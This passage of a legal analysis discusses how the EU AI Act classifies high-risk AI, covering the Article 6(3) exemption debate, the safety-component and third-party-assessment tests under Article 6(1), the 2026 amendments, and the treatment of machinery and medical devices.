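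The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society organisation, asked the Commission to revise the draft. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports the organisation's warning that several examples could lead to inconsistent application of the Act. The CV database and the sourcing tool support this concern, as does the treatment of sole traders. Two examples that lead to different conclusions leave a provider uncertain, even if the Commission can reply that its examples are not meant to be exhaustive.

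Providers have some grounds for objecting that the draft reads the exemption too narrowly. Article 6(3) requires a system to meet only one condition, yet the Commission also denies the exemption to components of certain larger systems and excludes improvements that change a person's position. In the Commission's favour, the conditions are meant to identify systems that do not materially influence decisions. A broad reading of "preparatory" could exempt most hiring tools, because nearly all of them are used before a recruiter decides.

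The opposite objection is that providers still judge their own systems, as the 118 civil society organisations complained in 2023. Requiring an authority's approval in advance would address this, but it would delay harmless tools such as interview schedulers, and member states have been slow even to designate their authorities. Checking afterwards is easier to manage, but it depends on someone noticing the doubtful cases, which is harder now that the database no longer includes the provider's reasons.

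## AI in regulated products: the test and its 2026 amendments

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this rule if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, usually by an independent "notified body", before it goes on the market. The Article 6(3) exemption does not apply here, because it covers only the uses listed in Annex III.

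Annex I lists laws rather than products, so a provider first has to find out whether one of those laws covers its product, which can be a consumer good. The European Commission's draft guidelines also include AI supplied separately from the product, for example as a software update or a remote service. An AI system is a product in its own right if the provider sells it independently, it has its own intended purpose and a listed law regulates it directly, as machinery law does with certain software.

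### Safety components

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. Some product laws define the term differently, but only the AI Act's definition counts for classification.

Whether a component has a safety function depends on its intended purpose. A camera system that stops a robot when someone enters its work area has a safety function, as does a system that shuts down equipment when it detects gas. The European Commission also includes systems that predict when a part needs maintenance, if a worn part could hurt someone. This partly answers a question that the appliedAI researchers could not answer in 2023.

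The failure test covers systems that the provider built for a purpose other than safety. The draft's main example is software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the software is a safety component if the appliance is designed so that a fault in the software could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. Similarly, the provider of a lift door controller may only want the lift to run efficiently, but a door that closes at the wrong moment can injure a passenger.

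An ordinary smart thermostat meets neither test. It learns a household's routine to save energy, and if it fails, the rooms are too cold or the bill is too high. A thermostat whose failure could endanger someone's health would be a safety component.

A provider cannot easily avoid classification through careful marketing, because the result of the failure test depends on how the product works. Failure includes wrong outputs, delays and gradual loss of accuracy. Under the draft, the danger must be more than theoretical, and financial loss or inconvenience alone is not enough. Harm to health includes psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to carry out everyday tasks.

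### What changed in July 2026

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added a sentence to Article 3(14). A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The draft guidelines interpret "safety function" in almost the same way.

Article 6 also has three new paragraphs. Under paragraph 1a, an AI system is not a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Despite this exclusion, paragraph 1b makes a system a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. The gas appliance's software optimises performance, which suggests that paragraph 1a excludes it, but the risk of carbon monoxide makes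 it a safety component under paragraph 1b.

| AI system | Safety component under the May 2026 draft? | Under the amended law? |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency software in a gas appliance, where a fault could cause carbon monoxide | Yes | Yes, under paragraph 1b |
| Ordinary smart thermostat | No | No, under paragraph 1a |
| Lift door controller | Yes | Yes, under paragraph 1b |
| Music recommendations in a connected toy | No | No, under paragraph 1a |
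| Targeting system for a crop sprayer that could miss people nearby | Yes | Yes, under paragraph 1b |

The amendments don't change the classification of any of these examples. In recital 7 of the amending law, the legislators justified the change by the risk that the old definition would make too many systems high-risk, but they kept the failure test and repeated it in paragraph 1b. The amendments mainly give providers of convenience features a firmer basis for a conclusion they could already have reached.

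It is less certain whether paragraph 1b covers damage to property. Suppose the scheduling software in a gas boiler fails during a frost, the pipes burst and the cellar floods, but nobody is in danger. Article 3(14) covers property as well as people, while paragraph 1b mentions only "health and safety". A provider could argue that paragraph 1a excludes the software and that paragraph 1b does not bring it back. However, paragraph 1b does not limit "safety" to people, and recital 7 refers to "persons or property", so paragraph 1b should probably be read to include property.

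Under paragraph 1c, a product does not meet the third-party condition if it needs a third-party assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. The paragraph gives electromagnetic interference and the distribution of radio spectrum as examples, provided they do not affect health and safety.

According to the European Commission, manufacturers can assess the safety of radio equipment, including connected devices, themselves, without a notified body and without having to apply harmonised standards. If such a device needs an outside assessment only for its use of the radio spectrum, its AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1), even if a fault in the AI could hurt someone.

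The thermostat with a dangerous fault is therefore the draft's closest example of a different result. It is still a safety component. If only radio equipment law applied to it, parts of the draft could have supported classifying it as high-risk, because that law makes self-assessment of certain aspects depend on harmonised standards. Paragraph 1c now rules out classifying it as high-risk on that basis. The draft already gave some support for this outcome, since it suggested that spectrum risks fell outside the concept of a safety component. The device can still meet the condition if another law in Annex I requires a third-party assessment of it for safety reasons.

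### When third-party assessment is "required"

The assessment procedures in EU product laws come from a common set, called modules A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. Most of the others involve a notified body. Some laws allow module A for certain products only if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

Suppose a company makes a ride-on toy car with an AI system that stops it at the top of a staircase. If the company applies harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements, toy safety law may let it assess the car on its own. Otherwise, the company needs a notified body to assess it. The dispute is about whether this car is "required" to undergo a third-party assessment.

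On a literal reading, third-party assessment isn't required, because the manufacturer can lawfully sell the car without it. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports that many businesses had assumed that self-assessment under module A kept their products out of the high-risk category. That reading of "required" is natural, and it gives manufacturers a strong incentive to follow the standards.

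In paragraphs 56 to 59 of its draft, the European Commission rejects the literal reading. It argues that manufacturers may choose a procedure but not their product's risk class. In its view, classification depends on whether the product faces "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale, either from a third party or through an equivalent mechanism, such as self-assessment with mandatory use of harmonised standards. It relies on recital 15 of the 2025 Toy Safety Regulation, under which the manufacturer's choice of procedure "should not affect the classification as a high-risk AI system".

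A recital to a law on toys is fairly weak authority for other products. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), staff of the German Accreditation Body, make a better argument in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They start from Article 43(3), which sets the assessment procedure for high-risk AI in regulated products. That article already covered manufacturers who "opt out" of a third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards (European Union, 2024). Jacobs and colleagues explain that manufacturers may opt out only if they also apply standards covering the AI Act's own requirements. If being able to opt out meant that a product was not high-risk, this rule would never apply.

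They therefore propose classifying a product as if its manufacturer had applied no harmonised standards. If the product law would then require a notified body, the third-party condition is met. By their count of the available procedures, this makes the high-risk group significantly larger than the literal reading does, adding toys and certain types of machinery and watercraft.

The amended Article 43(3) supports this interpretation. It now states that classification as high-risk "does not affect the choice of the conformity assessment procedure", including any option to rely on harmonised standards. Recital 20 adds that containing a high-risk AI system does not automatically mean a product needs a notified body. Both provisions imply that a product can be high-risk even if its manufacturer may assess it without a third party, which the literal reading rules out.

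The amendments let the toy company keep its choice of procedure. They don't expressly settle how its car is classified, because the legislators left the word "required" in Article 6(1) unchanged. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes the industry's route out of the high-risk category as "now closed". That was too strong for a non-binding draft, but the adopted text makes it hard to see how the literal reading could succeed in court.

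The Commission's phrase "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" is still broader than necessary. It does not appear in Article 6(1), and a provider could struggle to tell which other mechanisms are "equivalent" to a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues' test covers the toy car without this difficulty.

The choice of procedure may be of little practical use at first. A manufacturer can use self-assessment for a product with high-risk AI only if it applies harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III. According to Parliament's timeline, *AI Act*, the only standard published by October 2026 concerns quality management, which is in Section 3. Unless the missing standards or specifications arrive before August 2028, the toy company will need a notified body.

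### Sections A and B

Both sections of Annex I count for classification under Article 6(1), but they lead to different duties. For products under Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the requirements of Chapter III apply directly, and the manufacturer shows compliance as part of the assessment that product law already requires.

Section B includes the laws on vehicles, aircraft and trains. AI in these products can be high-risk, but almost none of the AI Act applies to it. The requirements are supposed to come later, through changes to each sector's own laws. A lane-assistance system that could steer a car into a collision is a safety component under the Commission's draft, but its manufacturer doesn't have to follow Chapter III.

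The amending law moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to that regulation by delegated act, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the relevant requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. This is stricter than for aviation, where the Commission only has to take the Section 2 requirements "into account".

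The classification test still matters for machinery, because the new requirements will cover only AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). Article 2(2) may cause confusion because its list of provisions that apply to Section B products mentions "Article 6(1)" but not paragraphs 1a to 1c. Those paragraphs define terms used in Article 6(1), so it would make little sense to ignore them for machinery.

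### The dispute over machinery

Manufacturers had argued for years that machinery law was enough. Orgalim (2022), which represents Europe's technology industries, said in its proposed amendments to the AI Act that the existing Machinery Directive already guaranteed safe machines, including those with AI. It based this claim on its own 2019 analysis, so it was not responding to the Act as adopted.

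The legislators accepted a more limited argument, that the two laws might overlap. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks, says the benefit is that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need separate assessments of its AI component under the AI Act and of the whole machine. But Article 43(3) already combined the two assessments for Section A products, so the benefit is more likely to come from having a single set of requirements written for machines. EUROGIP also points out that the actual effect depends on what the Commission puts in the delegated acts.

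The trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift with AI emergency braking that fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The system gives no warning to explain the failure and leaves no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They object that the transfer leaves workers in limbo for two years, and that standards cannot replace protections missing from the law. They also warn that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could exclude systems like this one.

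The postponement, not the transfer, causes the two-year wait, since the AI Act's requirements for products would not have applied before 2 August 2028 in any case. Meanwhile, the Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 with its own rules on software and autonomous systems. The greater risk comes after August 2028. If machinery had stayed in Section A, Chapter III would have applied to it automatically on that date. Now the Commission has to act first, and it has already missed its deadline for the classification guidelines.

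The current definition clearly covers the forklift's brake, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. It is less clear whether the brake meets the third-party condition. Machinery law requires a third-party assessment of safety functions that rely on machine learning "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as Jacobs and colleagues explain. A manufacturer whose braking model stays fixed after sale may argue that this requirement does not apply. If that argument succeeded and no other entry in the Machinery Regulation covered the forklift, its AI would not be high-risk, and the delegated acts would not have to cover it. The same problem existed under the 2024 text.

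The transfer also affects the duties of deployers, which are not on the list of provisions that the delegated acts must reflect. An employer using a machine with high-risk AI will therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent person to oversee it, although workplace safety law still applies. For a warehouse worker, the loss of that duty may matter as much as the manufacturer's paperwork.

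### Medical devices and overlapping duties

Medical devices stayed in Section A, so their manufacturers must comply with both device law and Chapter III. To address the overlap, Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 if a Section A law gives equivalent or higher protection and the AI Act's overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the necessary delegated acts by 2 August 2027.

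If the Commission found, for example, that the risk management rules for medical devices were equivalent to those in Article 9, it could relieve manufacturers of some of the AI Act's risk management duties. It would have to specify which systems and duties this covers. The power does not extend to deployers' duties, so a hospital using such a device would still have to meet its own.

Article 2(13) may have limited use. Recital 37 of the EU's amending law describes the Act's requirements as addressing risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, without duplicating product law. If that is right, there is little duplication to remove. Manufacturers will probably have more success showing duplication in duties on documentation or general risk management than in those on training data.

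Device manufacturers also have little sector-specific help with classification. The Commission's draft guidelines appear broad because they do not specify types of device, according to a comment in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems under the AI Act*. The Commission may issue more detailed guidance for individual sectors.

Jacobs and colleagues object to the product route more generally. Whether AI is high-risk depends on whether a product law requires a third-party assessment, but most of those laws predate the AI Act and take no account of how AI might make a product more dangerous. The advantage of this approach is that each product keeps a single risk classification. It works reasonably well where legislators have updated the product law for AI, as they partly did for machinery, and less well elsewhere.

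Jacobs and colleagues also criticised the assessment procedures. Under the 2024 text, an assessor could approve some products without examining the manufacturer's quality management system. That examination matters for AI whose behaviour changes after sale. The November 2025 proposal would have added it but removed the checks on technical documentation, so some assessments might not have tested the AI system itself. The adopted Article 43(3) includes both the examination and the checks, which largely addresses this criticism.

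Article 6(1) has a gap for custom-made medical devices. Device law exempts them from third-party assessment unless they are implants in class III, the highest risk class. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs diagnosis or treatment, where a wrong decision could kill the patient. This software belongs to class III but is not an implant, so no notified body has to assess it and it is not high-risk under Article 6(1). The July 2026 amendments did not change this. Chapter III applies to the software only if it also has a use listed in Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients.
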